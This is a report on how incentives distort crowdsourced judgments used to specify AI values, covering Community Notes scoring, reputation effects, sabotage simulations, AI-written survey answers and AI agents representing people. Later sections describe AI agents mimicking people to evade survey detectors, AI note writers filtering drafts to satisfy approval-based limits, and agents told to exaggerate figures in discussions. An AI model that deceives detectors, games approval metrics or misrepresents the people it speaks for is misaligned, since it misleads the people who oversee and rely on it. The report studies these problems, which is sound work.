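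Some real projects to specify AI values have given participants a chance to gain by answering dishonestly. Anthropic's researchers filled a fixed number of places in the public constitution, so a participant who knew this could have voted against rules she found acceptable to make room for her favourite. When a project reweights answers by demographic group, participants could also gain influence by lying about their demographics. Hao and Duan cite studies in which workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk told such lies to qualify for better-paid tasks. In the earlier example of a study with too many young people, a participant under 40 who claimed to be older would have counted four times as much.

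Organisers could test for exaggeration by telling a random half of contributors that they will average the answers, and the other half that they will take the median. If the first half gives more extreme answers, some people in that half are probably exaggerating.

A contributor acting alone has little to gain from exaggerating in a large project. If organisers average 1,000 reports, Cal moves the result by only 0.0004 when he reports 1.0 instead of 0.6. An organised group can gain more. If 100 of the 1,000 people share Cal's ideal of 0.6 and all report 1.0, they move the average by 0.04. If organisers used the median instead, the group would gain nothing by exaggerating, provided the median of honest reports was already below 0.6.

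## What do reputation scores do to dissent?

Reputation scores summarize contributors' past records and determine what they may do or how much their input counts. Such scores can give a contributor a reason to echo other people, even when she can't gain by exaggerating, if agreeing now earns her more influence later. No AI value project seems to have tried reputation scores on real contributors, so most of the evidence comes from Community Notes.

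X publishes the notes, the ratings and the code that combines them, so outsiders can rerun the system and change its parts. Some people want AI companies to copy the system. In an essay for AI Frontiers, Audrey Tang suggests "Reinforcement Learning from Community Feedback", which would reward a model for answers that people with opposing views find reasonable.

### How the bridging model scores a note

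Suppose a post claims that a new vaccine has killed thousands of people, and a contributor writes a note citing the official figures. Other contributors rate the note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). X then fits a model to everyone's ratings of every note:

predicted rating = μ + h + i + (f × g)

- μ is how generous raters are overall.
- h is how much more or less generous this rater is than others.
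- i is the note's helpfulness, once the other terms have explained what they can.
- f is the rater's position on a scale of viewpoints, and g is the note's position on the same scale.

The product f × g is positive when the rater and the note are on the same side, and negative when they are on opposite sides. The model infers these positions from which raters tend to like the same notes, without being given any left or right labels.

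Only i counts towards a note's helpfulness score, and X generally shows a note to the public if that score is at least 0.40. Take 100 equally generous raters, 80 at position 1 and 20 at position −1, with μ at 0.2:

| Note | Helpful ratings from the 80 | Helpful ratings from the 20 | g | i |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appeals to both sides | 64 | 16 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Appeals to one side | 80 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

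Each note is liked by 80 out of 100 raters, but only the first passes. The model attributes the second note's popularity to most raters sharing its viewpoint.

The real calculation also pulls every estimate towards zero so that a few early ratings don't decide the result. In *Needs More Ratings*, Laprevotte (2026) calculates that each note in effect starts with about nine imaginary ratings of zero helpfulness. A note that would eventually score 0.6 therefore needs 18 ratings to reach 0.40, and one that would eventually score 0.5 needs 36. A helpful rating can also lower a note's score. If the model predicted 0.8 from a generous rater who shares the note's viewpoint, her rating of 1 adds only 0.2 of new support, which lowers the score of a note at 0.40.

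Laprevotte examined about 530,000 undecided notes that passed all the main tests except this one. About a third would have passed it too with more ratings like the ones they already had. So a note that both sides like can still fail because too few people rated it.

### What contributors can earn or lose

In September 2022, Twitter announced that new contributors would start with a Rating Impact of zero and have to reach five before they could write notes. Their score rises when they rate a note before its outcome is known and their rating matches that outcome. Writers also have a Writing Impact score, which rises when their notes end up rated Helpful. *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that writers lose the ability to write if at least three of their last five notes end up rated Not Helpful.

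Another score, used by Community Notes, determines whose ratings count. *Contributor helpfulness scores*, part of the system's documentation, describes two rounds of scoring. A contributor's ratings enter the second round only if at least 66% of her earlier ratings matched the final outcome. If 60 of her 100 ratings matched, her ratings don't count in that round. They would have counted if she had gone along with the expected outcome on six of the 40 notes where she disagreed.

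Writers face a stricter test, because their own ratings count in the second round only if they have written at least five Helpful notes for every Not Helpful one. By this measure, a writer would do better to skip a note on abortion even if they thought it was twice as likely to end up Helpful as Not Helpful.

Two features make the system gentler on dissenters than a cash bonus for matching the majority. Most notes never get a final status, and disagreeing about those doesn't lower anyone's score. The final status also depends on both sides, so nobody loses points merely for rejecting a note that only the larger side likes. But the system places viewpoints on a single scale, so someone whose views fit neither side can lose points whenever the two sides agree with each other.

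### Did contributors start to conform?

Alimohammadi and colleagues looked for changes in behaviour after the September 2022 announcement, using 1 October as the dividing line. X doesn't publish its estimates of contributors' positions, so the researchers ran X's code on ratings from June 2022 to May 2023 to reconstruct them for each week. They called the side with more raters the majority and the other side the minority.

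The minority's share of raters fell from 41.6% to 36.2%. Those who remained in the minority also moved closer to the centre, from an average distance of 0.52 to 0.41. Among 1,202 people active both before and after the change, viewpoint predicted ratings of notes less well, with the correlation between ratings and the f × g term falling from 0.79 to 0.53.

Contributors also seem to have moved away from controversial topics. The share of newly annotated posts on such topics fell by 3.4 percentage points. Contributors in the minority cut the share of their ratings that went to controversial notes by 7.5 points relative to other contributors. They didn't rate fewer notes overall, which suggests that they switched to safer subjects instead of giving up.

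The definition of "controversial" is debatable, because the main list included arguments over the footballers Messi and Ronaldo but left out climate change. But the researchers got a similar result when they defined a controversial note as one that the two sides rated very differently.

Their explanation is that contributors compromise between what they think and what they expect the outcome to be:

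rating = w × own view + (1 − w) × expected outcome

Suppose a contributor would privately give a note 0.2 but expects it to end up at 0.8. If w is 0.75, she reports 0.35. If w is 0.5, she reports 0.5. The researchers assume that w is lower for more controversial notes, because people are more anxious to match the outcome when they could easily be on the wrong side of it. The opposite is also plausible, because people may be least willing to shift their ratings on the subjects they care about most.

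Alimohammadi and colleagues prove that if contributors behave like this, the model will misjudge the helpfulness of at least one note, however many people rate it. It will also underestimate the size of the minority, because people only slightly on the minority side will appear to belong to the majority.

### Was the new rule responsible?

The timing is a serious problem for this explanation. The September rule applied only to new contributors. BGR's *Twitter's Community Notes Feature Is Getting More Restrictive* (2022) reports that Twitter extended it to everyone on 21 December. The 1,202 people had all joined before October, and the comparison used their ratings up to 1 January. For all but the last 11 days of that period, then, they didn't need any Rating Impact to write notes.

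The same problem affects another of the paper's tests. Between October and January, people who had joined before October moved towards the majority, while those who joined later hardly moved. Alimohammadi and colleagues take this as a sign that the earlier contributors were reacting to the policy. But the later contributors were the ones it applied to for most of that time. They may have conformed from their first rating and so shown no change, but the data can't confirm that.

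Older contributors could still have changed their behaviour because they expected the rule to apply to them eventually, or because they wanted a good score for its own sake. The 66% test may also have worried them, but it can't easily explain a change in October. The documentation refers to rule changes in May 2022, so the test probably existed before September.

That autumn, Twitter was also admitting larger groups of contributors and showing notes to more people, and it relaxed its definition of a helpful note. Elon Musk bought the company, and the United States held midterm elections. Because the model places people relative to one another, many new raters could shift the estimated positions of people who hadn't changed.

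The size of the effect also depends on the version of X's code. Between the autumn and the new year, the minority's share among older contributors fell by 6.6 points with the 2022 version and by 3.0 points with part of the 2025 version. Conformity is a reasonable explanation for some of this decline, but the study doesn't show how much of the change the reputation scores caused.

### Less polarised, or less candid?

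In November 2026, another group, Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, published a more positive account of a similar trend in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*. They studied an earlier change. Until the end of February 2022, a note needed helpful ratings from at least 84% of its raters, whatever their views. Twitter then introduced the bridging model and told contributors about it in a banner.

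Bertani and colleagues compared the eight months before the switch with the seven months after it. Contributors' estimated positions became less sharply divided into two camps, even among people who took part in both periods. The researchers also mapped who rated whose notes favourably and scored the result on a scale where 1 would mean two perfectly opposed camps. The score fell from 0.74 to 0.65. Contributors were less likely to divide along the same line every time, even though the share of negative relationships between them rose from 32% to 39%.

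Their data end on 30 September 2022, the day before the cutoff date in *Auditing the Auditors*. Ratings were therefore already becoming less partisan before the period Alimohammadi and colleagues studied for effects of Rating Impact, and part of the change they found may be a continuation of that trend. That trend probably doesn't explain the whole change, because they also found a small, sudden drop in polarisation at the start of October.

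Bertani and colleagues suggest that ratings became more negative because new contributors needed Rating Impact, and spotting a flaw in a note is easier than checking its sources. The requirement can't explain much of the increase in negative ratings, because Twitter introduced it in the last month of their data.

The two papers give different explanations for less partisan ratings. Bertani and colleagues think contributors may have begun to judge notes on their merits because only notes with support from both sides would appear. Alimohammadi and colleagues think people in the minority were hiding their views. Both could be right about different people, and public ratings alone can't show which explanation matters more.

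X could test whether reputation scores discourage dissent by telling a random half of contributors that their next 50 ratings will count towards whether notes are shown but not towards their own scores. If those people rate no differently from the rest, the scores probably aren't holding back much dissent. If they disagree with the expected outcome more often, independent experts could check the notes they disagreed on. If the extra disagreement comes mainly from people rejecting accurate notes from the other side, the scores had been restraining bias. If the experts often agree with the dissenters, the scores had been suppressing useful objections.

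Bertani and colleagues asked outsiders to judge 160 notes. The notes from after the switch did somewhat better on average, but the difference could easily have been due to chance.

### How much depends on a few people?

Reputation scores can determine whether someone's rating counts, but they don't stop a contributor with a good record from rating thousands of notes. In *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes*, Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues (2026) analysed about 184 million ratings from 1.3 million people and found that about 20% of raters supplied 80% of the ratings. Where the researchers could identify the party of a post's author, the most active tenth of raters were also the most partisan, and leaned Republican.

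The researchers then reran X's code without the most active raters. Removing ten people hid 4,587 notes, or 3% of those on display. Removing the top 10,000, who make up less than 0.8% of raters, changed much more. The new list of notes with Not Helpful status overlapped with the original by only 69%.

Many notes have barely enough ratings, so removing any large batch would leave some of them with too few. The result therefore doesn't mean that ten people were imposing their politics on everyone else. A fairer test would also remove the same number of ratings at random and compare the results. Still, X depends heavily on a few people's willingness to keep rating, and a project to specify AI values that relied on a few people in the same way would depend on those people's values.

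### Can a small group bury a note?

The 66% test is supposed to catch people who rate in bad faith. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, tested it by running X's code on simulated ratings of 20,000 notes. They knew each note's true helpfulness because they had set it themselves. Some simulated raters were saboteurs who marked down notes that deserved to appear.

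The filter caught most saboteurs while they were rare. Once they made up about 12% of raters and sabotaged every helpful note they rated, the filter stopped working, and X's code published none of the helpful notes. The filter judged raters against the outcomes of notes, and by then there were enough saboteurs to change those outcomes, so their ratings no longer looked unusual.

Saboteurs who attacked only one side's notes were harder to notice. When they made up about 20% of raters, they kept all the helpful notes they targeted out of public view, while the other side's notes appeared as usual. Far fewer saboteurs could be enough if honest raters were polarised or rated mainly one side's notes. In the worst case, 5% of raters could block 90% of the notes they targeted. The simulation made sabotage fairly easy, since the saboteurs could recognise helpful notes and never hesitated. Even without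 saboteurs, at least 30% of helpful notes failed to appear under realistic conditions.

People have tried this on Community Notes. Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace Community Notes* describes a Telegram channel with more than 160,000 subscribers, whose owner asked them to vote down a note on one of the owner's posts. About a day later, the note lost its Helpful status. The request may not have caused this, since a note's score can also fall without any coordination as more ratings come in. Reporters found at least 20 similar requests across this channel and one other.

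The filter can't distinguish honest objectors from saboteurs. If 3% of raters sincerely object to notes that everyone else likes, their records look like those of 3% who are trying to wreck the system, and the filter is likely to remove both groups. A group of 20% might escape it, whatever its motives. The filter is therefore most likely to remove small minorities, which are the least able to change the result anyway.

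### Do people leave if nobody sees their notes?

Only about one note in ten ever appears in public. *Community Notes Public Comments to the Oversight Board* (2025), by the research group ISD, reports that the number of active raters had stayed roughly flat for two years. It attributes this to weak incentives, since contributors rarely see their efforts make a difference. That is a sensible guess, but the number could be flat for other reasons.

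Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford tested this more directly in *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025), and have since updated their analysis with data up to June 2026. They compared new writers whose first note scored just above 0.40, the threshold for publication, with those whose first note fell just below it. Notes that close to the threshold should be of similar quality, so any difference in what their writers did next probably came from publication.

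About 69% of writers whose first note narrowly missed publication wrote another. Publication raised that chance by an estimated 9.6 percentage points, but the margin of error ran from a fall of 3.3 points to a rise of 23.5, so the true effect could be large or zero. Laprevotte cites an earlier version of this work as showing that writers with a published first note were far more likely to return. The updated analysis doesn't support such a firm claim.

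Writers are leaving sooner than they used to, whatever the reason. Of those who started in the second half of 2023, 40% were still writing a year later, compared with 31% of those who started in the second half of 2024. During a fault in May 2025, when all notes briefly disappeared from X, the number of people writing or rating notes fell to 57% of its usual level. Those who carried on may not have noticed that the public couldn't see the notes.

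None of this shows whether people with minority views leave faster. They might, if their notes fail more often. Researchers could compare how long people on each side of the scale keep writing, and check whether a failed first note discourages one side more than the other.

### Rewarding consistency instead of agreement

Alimohammadi and colleagues propose a different way to decide whose ratings count:

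1. Fit the usual model, which predicts each rating from the note's helpfulness, the rater's generosity and the positions of both.
2. For each rater, measure how far the actual ratings were from the predictions, square those errors and take the average.
3. Give each rater a weight of 1 divided by that average.
4. Fit the model again using the weights.

A rater who is usually off by 0.1 gets a weight of 1/0.1² = 100, and one who is usually off by 0.5 gets a weight of 1/0.5² = 4. Someone who regularly disagrees with most people can still get a high weight if the model can predict when she will disagree. This is an advantage over the 66% test, which would penalise her for the same ratings.

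The researchers tested the method on ratings from mid-2023 to June 2024, predicting each week's ratings from the weeks before. The average error fell by 5.7% and the median error by 28%, so the method improved typical predictions much more than it reduced the biggest errors. These figures measure how well the model predicts ratings, not whether it chose more accurate notes or whether dissenters would speak more freely if X adopted the method.

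The proof that the weights work well also assumes that everyone rates honestly, and Alimohammadi and colleagues say that the effect on incentives is a separate question. They didn't test the method against people trying to cheat it. Some invented raters show what might happen:

| Rater | Usual error | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Always backs own side | 0.05 | 400 |
| Honest and steady | 0.1 | 100 |
| Honest on 95 notes, sabotages 5 | 0.1 on the 95, 0.9 on the 5 | 20 |
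| Often agrees with the other side | 0.4 | 6 |

The occasional saboteur loses four-fifths of the weight he would otherwise have had. This method handles him better than the 66% test, which he would easily pass. But he still has more than three times the weight of the honest rater whose answers the model often fails to predict.

A perfectly consistent manipulator would pass. Someone who rejects every note from the other side is very easy to predict, so he gets the highest weight in the table. The model should limit the damage, because it will attribute most of his ratings to his viewpoint rather than to the quality of the notes. Even so, the method gives the least weight to people who sometimes side with their opponents, and their support is some of the best evidence that a note appeals to both sides. It also gives contributors a new reason to misreport, since a conservative who likes a liberal's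 note would protect her weight by saying she doesn't.

X could cap the weights so that nobody counts for more than, say, five times as much as anyone else. This would limit what a predictable partisan could gain, but it would also lose some of the improvement in prediction.

### From judging notes to stating values

In a project on AI values, contributors who want to keep their influence would have the same reason to guess what others will say. It may be easier to guess how most people feel about assisted dying than how they will rate an obscure note. A few enthusiasts could supply most of the judgments, as happened with OpenAssistant, and an organised group could mark down rules it dislikes.

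The case for penalising disagreement is much weaker, however. A note usually makes a factual claim and cites a source, so repeatedly rejecting notes that people on both sides find accurate is some evidence of carelessness or bias. But someone who keeps rejecting rules about assisted dying that both sides accept may simply have different values. If a project gives her less influence as a result, it undercounts some of the values it set out to measure.

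The bridging model also sets aside information that a value project might want. On X, the f × g term captures the partisan part of a rating, and the system removes it to find notes with broad appeal. In a value project, that term may be the most interesting result, because it shows which groups want different things from a chatbot. A single scale would also be too crude, since a religious socialist may side with conservatives on euthanasia and with liberals on welfare, and the model would place her somewhere in the middle on both.

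When the two sides disagree about a Community Note, X leaves the post as it was, but a chatbot asked about assisted dying has to do something, even if it only declines to answer. If a proposed rule for the chatbot fails to win support from both sides, the developer's existing rule stays in force, so a deadlock favours the developer.

A project can use bridging without reputation scores, as Anthropic did for its public constitution. Participants had to vote before they could propose a rule, but how they voted didn't matter, so someone who had disagreed with everyone else on every vote could still propose one.

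## Do rewards attract careless, faked or AI-written answers?

A contributor who gets ten cents per comparison earns $6 an hour if she spends a minute on each one, and $36 an hour if she spends ten seconds. A fixed fee per survey creates a similar incentive to rush. Hourly pay removes that incentive but rewards working slowly. Reference questions with undisputed answers will catch some people who click without reading, but a contributor can read everything, pass every check and still have no opinion to report.

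### Answers without opinions

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) sorts contributors' answers by how much they reveal about values. A "non-attitude" reveals nothing, since the person has no view and answers only because the task requires it. A "constructed preference" is one the person forms on the spot, so it reveals something but could easily change next time. A genuine preference stays fairly stable. Other answers are "measurement artefacts", which come from misreading or misunderstanding the task.

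To tell these apart, organisers can ask the same question again later, reword it, swap the order of the answers, or compare a person's answers to several questions about the same value. None of these tests catches a contributor who always takes "helpful" to mean something different from what the organisers meant.

The researchers found 44 cases in the PRISM dataset where someone had rated the same answer to the same prompt at least twice, with scores 15 or more points apart on a 100-point scale. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then 54. The researchers classed 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artefacts and one as a genuine but unsettled view.

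The researchers classified all 18 cases involving greetings and other small talk as non-attitudes, largely because they assumed that nobody has a real preference about a greeting. They also examined only inconsistent answers, so the figures don't show how common non-attitudes are overall.

In a second dataset, PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful prompts were. For three pairs of prompts that the researchers considered equivalent, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a reworded version. However, the group as a whole rated the first wording 15 points more harmful, so people may have seen a difference that the researchers didn't.

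### Whom does a consistency filter remove?

Ghafouri and colleagues then split the PluriHarms raters into a more consistent and a less consistent half. They simulated panels of five people and took a majority vote on whether each prompt was harmful. Leaving out the less consistent half reversed the vote for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average, so a chatbot trained on their judgments alone would probably refuse more requests.

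But the measure behind this split doesn't record whether people contradicted themselves. It is

inconsistency = variance of a person's ratings on one theme / variance expected from a random set of that person's ratings.

One rater might give five prompts about drugs ratings of 75, 80, 80, 80 and 85, which have a variance of 10. Another might give 10 to the two prompts that ask about staying safe and 90 to the three that ask for recipes, a variance of 1,536. If random sets of either person's ratings had a variance of 900, their inconsistency scores would be 0.01 and 1.7. The second rater would count as inconsistent for making a sensible distinction between safety questions and requests for recipes.

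Keeping only the less consistent half of the raters also reversed the results on 11 prompts, compared with 17 for the more consistent half. Some of the change may therefore come from simply having fewer raters. Dropping a random half would have been a useful comparison.

Age, politics, education and other traits barely predicted who was inconsistent, so the filter probably doesn't remove a particular demographic group. But it removes people who are more permissive about harm, an attitude a value project should be measuring. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would produce a better model.

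Repeating identical questions is a fairer test and costs little. By one estimate, repeating 5% of the items would add $250 to a $5,000 project. How organisers should treat inconsistent answers depends on the question. They lose little by discarding erratic ratings of a greeting, and an artefact in the ratings may only mean that the instructions need rewriting. But someone who wavers on assisted dying may be torn, and discarding her answers would leave only those of people who feel certain. Organisers could let her say that she is torn. They shouldn't pay a bonus for consistency, because anyone could earn it by rating everything 50.

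### False claims and extra accounts

People lie about more than their demographics to reach better-paid tasks. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) claim experience or devices they don't have, according to studies that Hao and Duan cite. Organisers can make such lies harder by not revealing which answers qualify people for a task.

Someone with five accounts can collect five fees and, in a project on AI values, cast five votes. For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran the same short survey about drones and privacy on MTurk and Prolific in the summer of 2025. On MTurk, 20 of the 49 participants had closely related internet addresses, while none of the 50 on Prolific did. A few people may have been running several accounts, but people who share a network would produce the same pattern. Identity checks would show which explanation is right, but they would also put off contributors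 who have good reasons to stay anonymous.

### How many paid answers come from AI?

Xu and Malkin mainly looked for answers written by AI. They recorded what participants typed, copied and pasted. They suspected AI use if someone copied the survey's text and pasted in text from elsewhere, pasted something into every open question, or admitted to using AI. They suspected 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% of those on MTurk.

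All the participants had an approval rate above 98% for past work and earned the equivalent of $15 an hour, so neither past record nor pay explains the difference. The researchers could not tell for certain who had used AI. For example, their method would miss anyone who retyped a chatbot's answer. They also collected the data before AI agents that can fill in a web page by themselves were widely available, so the figures may be out of date.

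The suspected AI users don't seem to have saved time. They took about ten minutes, compared with six for everyone else, though the difference could be due to chance. Perhaps they wanted to avoid effort, or were doing other things at the same time. An organiser who excluded people for finishing too quickly would have missed most of them.

Xu and Malkin asked one group on Prolific not to use AI and flagged nobody in it, but they had flagged only four of 50 people in a group that wasn't asked. On MTurk, blocking copy and paste seemed to reduce AI use, though the estimated rate was still at least 27.5%. With the block in place, 29.4% of participants gave useless answers, such as replying "yes" to an open question.

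Many researchers may not be checking for AI-written answers. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) surveyed 100 researchers who had collected written answers from crowds, and 44 had noticed some written by AI. Only five of those 44 had used an automated detector, and about 14% had kept the answers without treating them differently.

### Detectors can punish careful people

*Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (Wang, Mamaev and Leckie, 2026) tested detectors using three surveys from before 2020, which people must have answered themselves. An AI model read each person's answers and described the person's style and concerns. An agent then filled in the survey imitating that person, and could skip questions as a person might.

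Existing detectors were fairly good at spotting answers a model had written from the question alone, but did little better than chance against these agents. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of real people, the best existing detectors caught 12.0% of the agents, and a new method caught 27.7%.

If 100 of 1,000 submissions came from agents, the new method would catch about 28 of them and wrongly flag 45 people. It looks for respondents who answer many questions, stay on topic, never write very short answers, and write about the same amount each time. A conscientious person might do all of these things, so an organiser who refused to pay everyone the method flagged could punish some of the best contributors. The method also needs several written answers from each person, so it wouldn't work for a project that collects only comparisons.

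### When a model answers its own survey

A faked answer about brand preferences wastes a marketing firm's money. A developer that asks the public how its chatbot should behave has the further problem that people may submit the chatbot's answers instead of their own.

Suppose 60% of people would prefer a religious answer to "I'm struggling with a loss", but 30% of contributors, with the same mix of views as everyone else, leave the choice to a chatbot that always picks the secular answer. The survey records

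0.7 × 60% = 42%

support for the religious answer, so the secular one wins. If the developer trains its next model to give the winning answer, that model will pick the secular one in the next survey too, and the result will be 42% again. The public appears to have confirmed the policy twice.

The error would shrink if the model varied its answers in proportion to the votes. A model that picked the religious answer 42% of the time would raise the next result to 54.6%. But repeating the survey won't fix the error if the developer always trains the model to give the most popular answer.

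Xu and Malkin's results suggest that AI use can change what a survey finds. In open answers, 11.1% of suspected AI users wanted drone operators to delete their data, compared with 29.6% of other participants. The suspected AI users' answers were also more alike, which could make public opinion look more united than it is. But 41 of the 46 suspected AI users were on MTurk, so these differences may reflect the platform more than AI use.

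### Judging care from a user's choices

Developers can also collect comparisons from people using a chatbot for their own purposes. ChatGPT, for example, sometimes shows a user two answers and asks which is better. Users know what they wanted, but have little reason to choose carefully.

Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose taking one answer from a stronger model and the other from a weaker one. An attentive user should usually prefer the stronger model, while a careless one will pick it about half the time:

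chance of picking the stronger model = 1/2 + care × (m − 1/2)

Here m is how often a fully attentive user would pick the stronger model, and care runs from 0 to 1. If m is 0.8, a user who picks the stronger model 65% of the time has a care score of 0.5. The full method first estimates how care varies across all users, then uses that to estimate each user's score.

Cai and Li tested this on 400 simulated users who each made 50 comparisons, with another AI model supplying the attentive choices. Dropping the 20% of users who seemed least careful improved the trained model. In one test, its win rate against the original model rose from 58% to 64%, but in another it rose only from 67% to 68%.

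The method mostly assumes that m is the same for everyone. As Cai and Li acknowledge, it can't distinguish a careful user who prefers the stronger model 60% of the time from someone who would always prefer it but pays attention to only a fifth of the pairs. Someone who picks the weaker model 80% of the time clearly isn't choosing at random, but the method would rate her among the most careless because its care scores can't go below 0. She might be choosing carefully, for example if she is devout and the stronger model gives more secular answers.

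Cai and Li suggest estimating m separately for groups of users with similar interests, which requires the developer to know the right groups in advance. They also suggest rewarding attentive feedback with points or badges. But users could then earn points by guessing which answer came from the stronger model, and the developer would be rewarding agreement again. The method is better suited to questions where the stronger model's answer is more accurate or clearer and the two answers don't reflect different values.

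### AI note writers

AI contributors cause fewer problems when everyone knows they are AI. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposed letting both people and AI write notes, but letting only people rate them. Community Notes admitted its first AI writer that September.

*AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) reports on a field test of one such writer. About 13% of its notes ended up Helpful, a higher rate than 85% of human writers achieved, and 1.1% ended up Not Helpful, compared with 4.1% of notes by people.

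The platform's own AI writer is far more active. It wrote 41% of proposed notes and 52% of Helpful ones in June 2026, while using only 22% of volunteers' ratings, according to *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026).

AI writers must pass automatic checks on 50 trial notes before they can submit notes. After that, their daily limit depends on their hit rate, which is the share of their notes rated Helpful minus the share rated Not Helpful. A hit rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows 500. Notes written by people have an average hit rate of about 1.4%.

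This gives AI writers a strong incentive to propose only what raters are likely to approve. The platform's AI writer discards drafts that resemble its recent failures and may delete a note after only three ratings. This filtering saves volunteers from rating bad notes, but a value project that copied it might never let people vote on an unusual rule.

When AI writes a note, the credit goes to the AI writer's account, and raters see a label saying that AI wrote it. Volunteers' past judgments helped train the platform's AI writer, and users' requests help determine which posts it works on, but neither group shares the credit. This writer also uses several accounts, so a single account's score doesn't show how much influence the writer has.

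Readers have probably gained, since the number of Helpful notes per day rose by 86% in about a year. The effect on human writers is less clear. On 42% of posts with a Helpful note, only AI had proposed a note. Miller and colleagues think people saw the AI's note and felt no need to write their own. Some may instead have given up because the AI had already written one, and lost a chance to raise their Writing Impact.

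### AI representatives

An AI agent can also speak for a particular person. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, had 746 Americans help divide budgets for AI safety between four priorities. Each person took part in three ways and rated them out of ten:

| How the person took part | Average satisfaction |
|---|---|
| Spoke in a discussion with four AI agents | 7.6 |
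| Gave an interview to an agent, which then spoke for them | 6.9 |
| Gave an interview to a single AI, which wrote the policy | 6.1 |

Participants generally agreed that their agent had represented them accurately and had said nothing they wouldn't have said. But one felt that the agent had been "steamrolled", and another felt they had no agency in the discussion.

These people could comment on what their agents said because the experiment involved one short discussion at a time. Anthis and colleagues hope that agents will let people contribute to many more discussions than they could attend, including some that rely on private information from companies or governments. Few people would read hundreds of transcripts, and they might not be allowed to read those of confidential discussions. They would have to trust the organiser, which may be the developer whose policy is being discussed.

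Agents can also give people with the same views unequal influence. In 5,947 discussions between agents representing simulated people, those people had more influence if they told their agents to write more, cooperate less or state exact figures. Telling an agent to exaggerate the figures helped less than having it state them honestly. Among the models, Claude Opus 5 had the most influence and Mistral Large the least. Organisers could give everyone the same model and word limit, but people who knew how to instruct an agent would still have an advantage.

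If an agent persuades the group with an argument its owner never thought of, it would be misleading to credit her with it, or to blame her if it was bad. Organisers could keep her interview separate from the agent's messages and credit her only for the views she gave. They could also let her correct or withdraw what the agent said before the policy becomes final. Any payment should be for the interview, because a fee for each discussion would reward people for sending agents to hundreds of discussions.
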